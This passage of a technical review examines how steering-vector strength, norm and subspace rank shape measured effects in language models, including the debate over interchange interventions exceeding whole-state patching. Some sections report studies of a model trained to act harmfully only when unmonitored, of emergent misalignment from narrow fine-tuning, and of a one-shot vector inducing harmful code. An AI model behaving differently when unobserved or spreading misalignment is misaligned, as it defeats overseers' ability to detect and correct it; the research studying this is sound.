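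Real transformers also normalize the activation before computing logits, which limits even the log odds. Once αv is much longer than everything else in the activation, the normalized activation depends almost only on the direction of v, so the logits approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models, sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and measuring cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. The concept's frequency mostly followed an S-curve, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at large strengths. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In some layers the S-curve dipped because punctuation became the most likely token.

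A strength of 5 in one experiment can't be compared with 200 in another, because strength is a multiple of a vector whose length varies. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) therefore rescales vectors from different versions of a dataset to a common length before comparing them, so that a vector doesn't look better simply because it is longer.

The effect of strength also depends on the layer. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues found that as strength increased, the score for expressing the concept rose and then fell in the earlier layers they tested, but roughly kept rising in later layers. Higher strength always made responses less relevant to the instruction, whichever method had produced the vector.

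The apparent damage also depends on the measure of quality. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures the cross-entropy of the steered text under the unsteered model, with a system prompt that requests the aligned behaviour. For two of its three steering methods, this cross-entropy is lowest near the strength that works best, so text quality by this measure improves before it declines as steering strength increases. The same is true of the third method for compassion, but for honesty the cross-entropy rises at higher strengths.

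### Rescaling a vector and re-optimizing it

Each of these curves shows the effect of scaling a single vector without changing its direction. A different experiment repeats the search at each norm budget, so the direction can change as the budget grows. The two kinds of curve can differ greatly, but people often read the first as if it were the second.

Suppose a perturbation consists of two numbers, x and y, and its effect is x + y/2 − x²/2. When the norm is very small, the best direction is that of the gradient at zero, (1, ½). The table compares scaling up a perturbation in that direction with finding the best perturbation at each norm.

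| Norm | Effect of the rescaled vector | Effect after re-optimizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.93 |

The rescaled vector becomes harmful because it keeps moving along x, where the returns diminish and then reverse. A new search at norm 3 finds a vector that lies mostly along y. If the search succeeds, the re-optimized curve can't fall as the budget grows. A decline in a rescaling curve therefore shows that one direction has stopped working, but a better one may exist at that norm.

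The effect of a shortened vector can be smaller than the largest effect possible at its new norm. The best perturbation at norm 3 has an effect of 0.72 when scaled down to norm 1, while a search at norm 1 finds one with an effect of 0.82. If a vector stops working when shortened, a different vector of the shorter length might still work.

This may have affected the supervised steering vector in *AXBENCH*, which scored lowest of all the steering methods. On a scale from 0 to 2, it scored 0.026, compared with 0.239 for the difference between means and 0.894 for prompting. Training added the vector at its learned length, but testing multiplied it by strengths based on the concept detector's largest activation, so the tested lengths may not have included the learned one. It is unclear how much of the low score this explains.

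A method for finding steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance gives more direct, though informal, evidence that small-norm directions can mislead. It fixes the norm of a vector at an early layer and searches for the direction that most changes a later layer's activations. Researchers then read the model's output to see what the vector does. They can repeat the search, requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, which tends to turn up different behaviours.

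When the objective is the squared change in a later layer, its slope is zero at the zero vector, where the objective is at its minimum. The best direction for very small vectors is therefore the leading eigenvector of the objective's Hessian. On one prompt in Qwen-1.8B, the first few eigenvectors had no interesting effect at any norm, and finding useful vectors seemed to require gradient descent at the full norm. If so, the directions to which the later layer is most sensitive under small perturbations poorly predict what larger ones can do.

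### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for one behaviour

A 2024 experiment used this search to produce a puzzle. It found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that all make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. This small chat model has a width of 2,048, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The procedure was:

1. Run the unsupervised search at layer 8 with the norm fixed at 7, and choose a vector that makes the model answer in Python.
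2. Add that vector on a single prompt and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over token positions.
3. Train a new vector at layer 8 by gradient descent so that the average at layer 16 matches the recorded one.
4. After every training step, remove any component along the original vector or along a vector found earlier.
5. Add the finished vector to the list and start again.

Only the first search used a fixed norm. The later vectors had no norm constraint during training, and the ones that worked grew to a norm of about 20.

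The procedure produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths shrank to zero. Most vectors up to the 800s made the model write code, usually Python but occasionally something that looked like JavaScript. From about the 1,030th onwards, most did not. The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under each vector and those under the original vector stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector, then jumped. The vectors had a similar effect on other prompts, so they had not just overfit to the training prompt.

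Some of the vectors had no coding effect when shortened from norm 20 to norm 7, the norm at which the original vector worked, and the model gave its normal reply. Those directions therefore need a norm above 7, but the experiment did not include a search for new orthogonal vectors at norm 7. It also did not measure precisely how large a norm each vector needs. The original vector might have worked below 7, and the later vectors might have been longer than necessary because there was no penalty on length.

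In a follow-up, different coding vectors produced nearly collinear activations at layer 16 on an unrelated question about feeding a cat. The activations were less closely aligned for the last vectors in the list, which also produced code less reliably. Randomly chosen vectors did not produce similar activations. The search trained each vector to match the same state at layer 16, which partly explains the agreement. But the agreement carries over to a new prompt, and it suggests that the vectors produce code in the same way from layer 16 onwards. How orthogonal changes at layer 8 converge by layer 16 is still unexplained.

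### Can one hidden direction explain them?

Each vector may work because it has a small component along a single coding direction in the model. Orthogonality limits how large these components can be. If v₁, …, vₙ are orthogonal unit vectors and u is any unit vector, the squares of their cosines with u add up to at most 1, so the cosines can't all be above 1/√n. At most 11 orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of 0.3, the value one early explanation assumed. With 800 vectors, the cosines can't all be above about 0.035.

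In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of 1/√2,048, or about 0.022, with any given direction. The cosine for the weakest of the 800 vectors can be at most 1.6 times that, which is still very small.

A large norm could compensate for a small cosine with the coding direction. A vector with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.71 along that direction at norm 20, and 0.25 at norm 7. If the model starts writing code only when this component reaches, for example, 0.6, all 800 vectors could work at norm 20 and fail at norm 7. The original vector would need a cosine of only 0.09 to work at norm 7.

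The explanation accounts for the number of vectors and for the failure at norm 7. But it also implies that about 5% of random vectors with a norm of 20 should make the model write code, since that share has a component of at least 0.71 along any given direction. The random vectors in the follow-up showed no sign of this, although that is evidence against the explanation only if they also had a norm of 20.

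Averaging the vectors is a better test, because if every vector has a component of about 0.71 along the coding direction, their average does too and should work just as well. The averages of the first 20 vectors (norm about 4.5) and the first three (about 11.5) had no coding effect, while the average of the first two (about 14) sometimes produced code. The norms differ because averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. Multiplying the averages by √n, which returns them to the original length, restored the coding effect.

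These results rule out a model in which only the component along one fixed direction matters. They look more like a threshold on the norm of the whole perturbation, at roughly 14 for these directions. That estimate is very rough because it comes from reading a few outputs.

The averages are also evidence against any first-order explanation. To first order, a single gradient determines the effect of every vector. If 800 orthogonal vectors of norm 20 all had the same first-order effect, a vector along the gradient would match them with a norm of at most 0.71, and their average would keep the full effect despite its smaller norm. The layers between 8 and 16 must therefore respond nonlinearly over this range, so the √(k/d) law from the previous section can't explain the result.

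Another proposal is that the model represents common features many times. Coding is common in the training data, so the model might have hundreds of separate representations of it. Rarer behaviours should then have fewer vectors. KL divergence at first seemed to confirm this for two other behaviours, replying as an alien species and posing science problems, but a closer reading of the outputs suggested about 800 working vectors for each of these as well. If the number is about the same for common and rare behaviours, it probably reflects the network's geometry or the search method more than how often the model uses the feature.

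The vectors might also be adversarial, meaning they push activations into states that never occur on ordinary text. Their length of 20 suggests this, but the search never penalized length, and whether 20 is long for this layer depends on how much its activations normally vary. The vectors work across prompts, but this is only weak evidence that they aren't adversarial, because adversarial perturbations can also carry over between inputs.

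Repeating the search at several norm limits would separate these possibilities better than shortening vectors that have already been optimized. Under the single-direction explanation, the number of orthogonal vectors that work should grow with the square of the norm until it reaches the width of the model. If 800 work at norm 20, at least 98 should work at norm 7. If the effect instead depends on a threshold in total length, few or none should work at norm 7, and the number should rise suddenly at some higher norm.

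### Vectors trained on a single example

The coding vectors were trained on only one prompt, yet they worked on others. Directly optimized steering vectors can also generalize from a single input. Gradient descent adjusts such a vector to raise or lower the probability of a particular response to that input. This generalization is surprising because one would expect a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers to fit the training input and little else.

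One test used a model that its developers had trained to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios, but only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring the model. The researchers trained each vector on a single scenario in which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model switch to the harmful action in 93.4% of the scenarios where it normally behaved well. Subtracting it made the model behave well in 83.4% of those where it normally chose the harmful action. Subtracting it where the model already behaved well changed only 1.1% of choices, so the vector did more than disrupt the model, but adding it where the model already chose the harmful action reversed 15.9% of choices.

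These figures are for the best vector, and results varied considerably with the training example. Among the vectors with the largest norm, 15, the median vector performed well. Norm may therefore affect how well a vector generalizes as well as how strongly it acts on its own training example. A longer vector can push more inputs past the point at which the answer changes, even if its direction is poorly suited to them.

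Vectors trained on different examples for the same behaviour had low cosine similarity, like the orthogonal coding vectors. In one setting, moving in a straight line from one vector to another did not increase the loss. The midpoint of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 71% as long as either, so both vectors were probably longer than necessary. Averages of more vectors would be shorter still, and testing them would show how much of the length is unnecessary.

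Training on a single example also works in models that process both images and text. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) selects one informative example, trains a vector on it, and adds the vector to the activations of all image tokens. The same vector reduced errors on inputs other than the training example.

Generalization can also go further than intended. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector optimized to make a model write harmful code on one example also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training example did not specify whether the vector should affect only code or behaviour in general.

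### Effect per unit of norm

Norm might help explain why optimization tends to find a broad solution. If one direction produces more of the wanted effect per unit of length than another, gradient descent doesn't have to move as far along it to produce the same effect. Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model misbehave in many others, has compared solutions by their effect per unit of norm.

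*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compares a general solution, which spreads to other topics, with a narrow one that doesn't. An earlier report by the same team, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, describes the method. Training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the general solution. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To obtain a narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's responses outside medicine. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

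The comparison covered a steering vector, a rank-1 weight update and a rank-32 update, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. Each trained solution was multiplied by a range of factors, and the loss on the medical data was measured at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions.

A second test changed the direction of a solution x but kept its norm, by replacing x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise orthogonal to x and with the same norm. As ε grew, the loss increased faster for the narrow solutions than for the general ones. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions turned back into general ones.

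Effect per unit of norm distinguished the two solutions here, but it was higher for the broad side effect than for the narrow task. The general solution also changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. A high effect per unit of norm shows that the network responds strongly to a direction, but not that the direction represents what the researcher wanted to find.

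Another weakness of the comparison is that it rescales each solution after training, so it follows only two lines through the space of possible changes. A narrow solution trained under a tight norm limit might have a lower loss at that norm than the existing narrow solution scaled down to it. The penalty also added a second term to the narrow solution's training objective, which would normally raise its loss on the medical data even if narrow behaviour were no harder to represent. The narrow solution's return to the general one after the penalty ended is better evidence, because both solutions then had the same training objective.

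The difference may arise because a narrow solution has to distinguish medical questions from others. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a few medical questions on which the model fails to give the expected bad advice can add more to the loss than many small errors. A model that always gives bad advice avoids this penalty. Measuring the loss on each question would test this hypothesis.

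Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers on the general questions until the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general solution, but at a strength too low to show in their answers. Scaling up did not produce misaligned answers in models trained with a stronger penalty. A zero on a thresholded measure at one norm is therefore poor evidence that an intervention lacks a component, and testing at a few higher strengths can reveal one.

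Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without adding a penalty, by varying the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task. No strong run had better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, though the search covered only solutions that those schedules could find.

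Features of the training data could also produce some of these differences. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length produced much of the apparent recovery from emergent misalignment, which seemed to happen almost immediately after a few well-behaved examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the content, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. A comparison of loss at equal norm could mislead for the same reason if one solution lowers its loss partly by matching the length or style of the training responses.

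## Effect against rank when a learned subspace is swapped between inputs

A subspace interchange adds PPᵀΔ to the base activation, where Δ = h_s − h_b is the difference between the source and base activations. The two inputs determine Δ, so the search can only choose the subspace, whereas it can set the strength of a steering vector directly.

When a search adds a vector from a subspace, the best effect can't fall as the subspace is expanded, because the larger subspace still contains every vector in the smaller one. An interchange swaps every direction in its subspace, including any that work against the intended answer. At full rank it swaps the whole state, so its effect must equal that of whole-state patching. The effect can therefore rise well above its full-rank value at an intermediate rank, then fall back as the rank grows.

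### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a short calculation. Let w be the gradient of the log odds halfway between the two activations. (At that point, the second-order error in the whole-state effect cancels.) To first order, whole-state patching changes the log odds by wᵀΔ. Splitting Δ into the part inside the subspace and the rest gives

wᵀΔ = wᵀPPᵀΔ + wᵀ(Δ − PPᵀΔ).

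The effects of swapping the two parts separately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when swapping the other part alone would move the answer in the opposite direction. This holds for any subspace, however it was found, even if it doesn't cleanly isolate a variable.

For a set of input pairs, the matrix M = sym E[wΔᵀ] determines the average effect of a swap, where E averages over the pairs and sym averages a matrix with its transpose. Swapping along a unit vector u has a mean effect of uᵀMu, which lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. Patching the whole state has a mean effect equal to the sum of all the eigenvalues. The rank-k subspace with the largest mean effect is the span of the top k eigenvectors, and its effect is the sum of their eigenvalues.

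Suppose the width is 5 and the eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0, −0.5 and −2.5.

| Rank | Best subspace | Average random subspace | Worst subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | −3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.8 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of swapping the best subspace peaks at four times the effect of swapping the whole state. At rank 4 it is still 3.5 times the whole-state effect, because the subspace leaves out only the most harmful direction. The effect of swapping a random subspace follows the straight line k/d, as expected without any search.

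The choice of rank can inflate the result. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over the rank k. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the one with the largest effect will tend to choose the peak of this curve, where the learned effect exceeds the whole-state effect by the most.

### One pair and one angle

For a single pair, M has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) and ½(wᵀΔ − ‖w‖‖Δ‖). If the angle θ between w and Δ is below 90°, the best direction has

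(1 + cos θ) / (2 cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the same ratio, in the form ½(1 + 1/cos θ), for sets of pairs that share one gradient direction. At cos θ = 0.2, an angle of about 78°, both forms give 3.

Suppose ‖w‖‖Δ‖ = 5, so the whole-state effect is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. Its cosine with each is √0.6, so its effect is 5 × 0.6 = 3, three times the whole-state effect. The perpendicular direction in the same plane has an effect of −2, and the two effects add up to the whole-state effect of 1.

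The swap along the best direction, halfway between Δ and the gradient, is only 77% as long as Δ but moves the activation three times as far along the gradient as Δ does. Most of Δ is perpendicular to the gradient and has no first-order effect. Swapping along the halfway direction turns some of this perpendicular part into movement along the gradient.

Swapping along w alone, or along Δ alone, has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state. Only a direction that combines w and Δ can have a larger effect. If the whole-state effect is positive, such a direction exists unless w and Δ are parallel, which they almost never are in a space with thousands of dimensions.

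In this case, all the other eigenvalues are zero, so the best effect is 3 at every rank from 1 to d − 1 and falls to 1 at rank d. At a width of 4,096, the curve is flat for 4,095 ranks. The flatness comes from the shared gradient, and it would appear even if the differences between inputs were spread over many dimensions. A flat curve over ranks 1 to 64 therefore doesn't show that the variable occupies a single dimension.

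When a task has many possible answers, matching the whole-state effect can take more than one direction. Suppose two pairs have orthogonal gradients, and each pair's Δ equals its own gradient and has length 1. The whole-state effect is 1 for both pairs, but M has two eigenvalues of ½, so the best single direction achieves only half that effect, and matching it takes rank 2.

### What the training objective selects

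The network and the inputs determine the range of available effects, and the training objective determines where in that range the search ends. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding a larger effect. At rank one, such an objective leads the search towards the top eigenvector of M. A target-aimed objective is lowest at a chosen effect. One example is the squared difference between a pair's effect and its total effect T, the change in log odds when the whole input switches. Other methods, such as taking the difference between two class means or fitting a linear probe, choose a direction without considering its effect.

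DAS with cross-entropy is effect-seeking in practice, because training continues to reward a larger effect after the patched run has matched the source run. The loss reaches zero only when the patched model assigns probability 1 to the source answer, and a model rarely does that even when run on the source input.

Bao and colleagues (2026) replace this objective in a method called CDAS. They keep the interchange but train it to reproduce the source run's next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. They argue that maximizing the probability of an answer makes steering prone to overfitting. When the objective is to match a distribution, the search has a stopping point, because overshooting the source run also increases the loss. The best match can still have an average effect above or below T when the pairs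 differ in ways that affect the rest of the vocabulary.

Reaching a target is also weak evidence that the search has found the right direction. In a high-dimensional space, many directions have the same average effect, and a loss that depends only on that average has the same value for all of them.

### Fourteen models at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested the theory at the readout, the last layer's activation at the last token position. Everything that affects the next token passes through the readout, so patching the whole state there has an effect of exactly T.

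They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and working out who receives an object in a sentence. This gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. For each one, they trained rank-one DAS with several objectives, starting each from the same three random directions, and measured the effects on test pairs.

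With cross-entropy, the median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. In 1,124 combinations, at least one direction had an effect significantly above T, and cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of these. With a squared-error objective that targeted T, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. The CDAS objective gave medians of 0.91 T to 1.06 T per model, although individual results ranged from −0.15 T to 1.95 T. Since the starting directions were the same, these differences come from the objective. When training ran for ten passes instead of one, the effect with cross-entropy was still above T in 1,102 combinations, so unfinished training doesn't explain the excess.

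In tasks with only two possible answers, all pairs have nearly the same gradient direction at the readout. The median angle between this direction and the mean change in activation was 79.7°, for which the angle formula gives a ratio of 3.3. With the angle measured on the training pairs, the formula predicted the largest effect of any single direction with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. For the movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M are 3.40 T and −2.38 T. Their sum is 1.02 T, close to the exact whole-state effect of T. Cross-entropy DAS reached 2.98 T on this task.

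Gemma-2-9B was the main exception. It passes its logits through a function that flattens large values, which makes the linear approximation less accurate. The largest measured effect exceeded the first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after the researchers removed the flattening.

In CausalGym's agreement pairs, the noun changes along with its number ("senators" against "minister"), but this does not explain the excess. If the change of noun favoured the original answer, the excess could be a sign of success, because whole-state patching would transfer both changes while a good direction would transfer only the number. However, changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 T. On new pairs that Tanyel and Ayvaz built to differ only in number, the median effect of DAS was 1.20 T to 2.14 T per model, almost the same as the 1.17 T to 2.09 T on the original pairs.

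The excess persists on new examples of the same kind. For prompts about attributes such as a city's language, cross-entropy DAS remained above T on held-out prompts in 223 of the 224 combinations where an excess was possible. The excess often disappears when the test examples differ more from the training examples. When the test sentences used different grammatical constructions, only 97 of 210 combinations still had any direction that exceeded T.

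The excess also grew with model size. Across three models in each of the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS relative to T increased from the smallest model to the largest by a median of 16 to 29%, depending on the task. Most of the increase occurred at the largest model in each family. In Qwen2.5 and Llama, that model also differed from the smaller ones in ways other than size.

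### The measured rank curve

The researchers then repeated the readout experiment at higher ranks. The table's middle column gives the number of combinations in which some subspace of that rank could exceed T, and the last column gives the number in which cross-entropy DAS did.

| Rank | Excess possible | DAS above T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,124 | 1,096 |
| 2 | 1,121 | 1,098 |
| 4 | 1,121 | 1,097 |
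| 16 | 1,148 | 1,127 |
| 64 | 1,148 | 1,127 |
| d − 1 | 1,149 | 1,129 |

When the interchange swaps all but one direction, the effect is still above T, although swapping the last direction too would bring it to exactly T. In two-answer tasks, the curve was as flat as predicted. The median ratio of DAS's effect at rank 64 to its effect at rank one was between 0.97 and 1.00, depending on the model. Excluding Gemma-2, the effect of a trained DAS subspace was not significantly above the sum of the k largest eigenvalues in any of 41,286 tests.

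One task, in which the model chooses between two names drawn from a set of twenty, behaved like the example with gradients at right angles. At rank one, no direction reached T in any model, and cross-entropy DAS had a median effect of 0.15 T to 0.23 T. At rank 16, its effect was between 1.13 T and 1.60 T, so an experiment limited to rank one would have missed the excess over T. The squared-error objective also failed to reach its target at rank one, and ended up about 80% away from T.

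The predicted curve can also overfit, as it did in the other tasks with more than two answers. When the researchers computed the eigenvalues from the test pairs, the predicted maximum grew by 0.36 T to 1.74 T between ranks 1 and 16, depending on the model, but the effect of trained DAS on those pairs changed by no more than 0.02 T. Eigenvectors from the training pairs also gained almost nothing on the test pairs (−0.02 T to 0.05 T). The additional eigenvalues therefore reflected accidental differences among the test pairs, so a predicted rank curve needs to be tested on held-out pairs, just as a trained subspace does.

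There are no measurements between rank 64 and rank d − 1. When all pairs share a gradient direction, the best effect should fall only at the last step. On tasks with many answers, it could decline gradually, as in the toy example, but the rank at which the decline would begin is unknown.

Restricting the search to a small subspace reduces the effect much more than limiting the number of dimensions swapped. For example, at a width of 2,048 and an angle of 80°, the best rank-one swap found by searching the full space has 3.38 times the whole-state effect. If the search is restricted to an eight-dimensional subspace, spanned by the direction in which the inputs differ and seven random directions, the best rank-one swap has only about 1.03 times the whole-state effect, because the subspace contains so little of the gradient.

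### Whole-state patching as a ceiling in earlier layers

Patching the whole state at a single position in an earlier layer usually has an effect different from T, because other positions also carry information about the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this effect G. It is an upper bound on what the network itself passes on from that position, but a learned patch can exceed it.

They measured G and trained DAS at 18,221 cells in six models with up to a billion parameters, where a cell is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS was significantly above G at 16,489 of these cells, by a median of 0.14 T.

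A position might have little effect when patched alone but matter in combination with another. The researchers therefore also patched each cell together with one other part of the sentence, and took as the reference the larger of the cell's effect alone and the effect it added to the other part. DAS still exceeded this reference at 15,998 cells. At 4,300 cells, DAS had a significant effect although whole-state patching had none by either measure. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04 T). Some of these cells may still matter only in combinations of three or more parts of the sentence, which this test would miss.

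Much of the excess effect comes through attention, the mechanism by which one token position reads from others. If the last position gives another position an attention weight of 0.01, the underlying score must rise by about 4.6 for the weight to reach one half. Whole-state patching may barely change this score if the attention mechanism is insensitive to the difference between the inputs. A learned direction can combine that difference with a direction that does affect the score, just as it can mix Δ with w at the readout.

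To measure this route, the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over G but left 90% of the total whole-state effect. For the second sentiment word in the movie review, holding attention fixed reduced the DAS effect from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, the same as the whole-state effect before attention was fixed.

Attention also limits what the first-order theory can predict. At 4,894 cells, at least one trained direction exceeded the largest eigenvalue of M, and holding attention fixed removed 85% of the DAS effect at those cells. The experiments inside the network used only rank one, so all the measured rank curves come from the readout, where the linear approximation is most accurate.

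The choice of target matters more here than at the readout. Training with a squared error toward T gave effects that exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T, close to the 0.11 T for cross-entropy, because this target requires the whole effect from a position that normally contributes only part of it. CDAS has the same problem, since its target is also the output of the full source run. It produced an effect in 3,720 of the 4,630 cells where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. The squared error gave effects near G only when its target was G.

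A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. When effects were summed over all cells except those from the name-choosing tasks, the difference between class means had 0.88 times the whole-state effect, the mean gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. This strongly supports the geometric explanation, because no optimizer chose the halfway direction.

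### Published benchmark scores

CausalGym ranks methods by their effect on the log odds, averaged over layers. In its published results for nine sizes of Pythia, the median score of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. DAS scores higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods do so in 112 of 1,740 entries.

Some of the gap between DAS and the other methods came from an error in the released code, which swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs and affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error and reran those tasks on five small models. The difference-of-means score rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and linear probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching. The simple methods therefore recover nearly all of the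 whole-state effect, and DAS ranks first because the benchmark gives higher scores to effects that exceed it. CausalGym also reports scores on control tasks with arbitrary labels, which can be used to correct the score for a whole task but not for a single position.

The benchmark's account of where information travels is better supported. One of its tasks tests whether a model treats "any" as acceptable after "no". CausalGym concluded from its DAS results for Pythia-1b that information about the negation moves from the start of the sentence to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching confirms this path. But from layer 6 to layer 8, DAS still has an effect of 1.1 T to 1.4 T at the negation word, where whole-state patching has an effect of at most 0.06 T. DAS results alone would suggest that the model is still using that word in these layers.

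Another published excess over 100% may be mostly noise. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that a single sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% when they patched it at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4%. None of the intervals in seven models lay entirely above 100%, partly because each test used only 22 to 28 prompts.

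### Dormant pathway or ordinary geometry?

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret such cases before this theory existed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned subspace can produce its effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

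Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third number, which carries the input to the output, hasn't changed. The output changed because variation in the disconnected first number activated the dormant second one. Makelov and colleagues call this apparent transfer of the input an interpretability illusion.

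They report a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that names Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the names, first among the hidden numbers of one layer's MLP (a small network inside each layer) and then in the activation after that layer. The table's GPT-2 rows give the percentage reduction in the log odds of the correct name, so at 100% the two names are equally likely on average.

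| Place | Whole-state patching | Single direction | Assessment by Makelov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | output rises by 4 | output rises by 4 | illusory |
| Inside the MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | illusory |
| Activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | faithful |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning they can't influence the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction and swapped along what remained, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They take this as evidence of an illusion, because the effect of a direction that the model really uses shouldn't depend on its disconnected part.

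Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider these effects a normal feature of activation geometry, because ordinary inputs cause variation in many directions that later parts of a network ignore. They also argue that the test would reject directions that everyone accepts. In the example network, the third hidden number clearly carries the input, but when they remove the disconnected part of its direction, only 20% of the effect remains, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

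That 20% depends on the length of the vector used for the swap. Removing part of a unit vector shortens it, and the reply swaps along the shortened vector, which points along the gradient (0, 2, 1). Swapping a one-dimensional subspace requires a unit vector. If the shortened vector is rescaled to unit length, the swap has the same effect as swapping the whole state, as it always does along the gradient, and the output is 5 again. The prediction in a footnote to the reply, that rescaling would make the loss larger, is incorrect.

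The broader objection still holds, though, because the supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Its connected part points along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of the effect, more than the direction that really carries the input. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this example, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of a direction can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction in the example network artificial, because rotating the hidden numbers would exchange the roles of the two directions.

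The reply by Wu and colleagues also questions the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component often supplies only part of a signal. The intervention reduced the average log odds by 46.7%, from about 3.5 to about 1.9, so the model still preferred the original name despite the large shift.

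Both sides can accept that, to first order, swapping along a direction u has an effect of (wᵀu)(uᵀΔ). The dormant part of u makes the first factor nonzero, and the disconnected part makes the second nonzero. If w and Δ are at right angles, patching the whole state has no first-order effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between them has an effect of ½‖w‖‖Δ‖. Swapping along the perpendicular direction in the same plane has an equal and opposite effect.

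Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their illusion can be described as two subspaces that both carry the variable and normally cancel, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair as a real mechanism. Wu and colleagues say they would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. The formula supports Makelov and colleagues on this point, because an opposing pair of directions exists whenever w and Δ are nonzero and not parallel. Finding such a pair is therefore no evidence that the network has two mechanisms.

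However, the size of an effect isn't enough to tell whether a particular direction is illusory. In the example network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching, so its effect isn't inflated. The direction in the activation after layer 8 does have an inflated effect, but Makelov and colleagues judged it faithful after tracing how later parts of the model use it.

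## Effect against the number of trainable parameters

Trainable parameters can store information, so an intervention with enough of them can memorize whatever outputs it is trained to produce. It can also use them to elicit an ability the network already has, which may require storing far less information. We can therefore ask both how much arbitrary behaviour a given number of parameters can force and how much existing ability they can elicit.

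### Forcing random tokens

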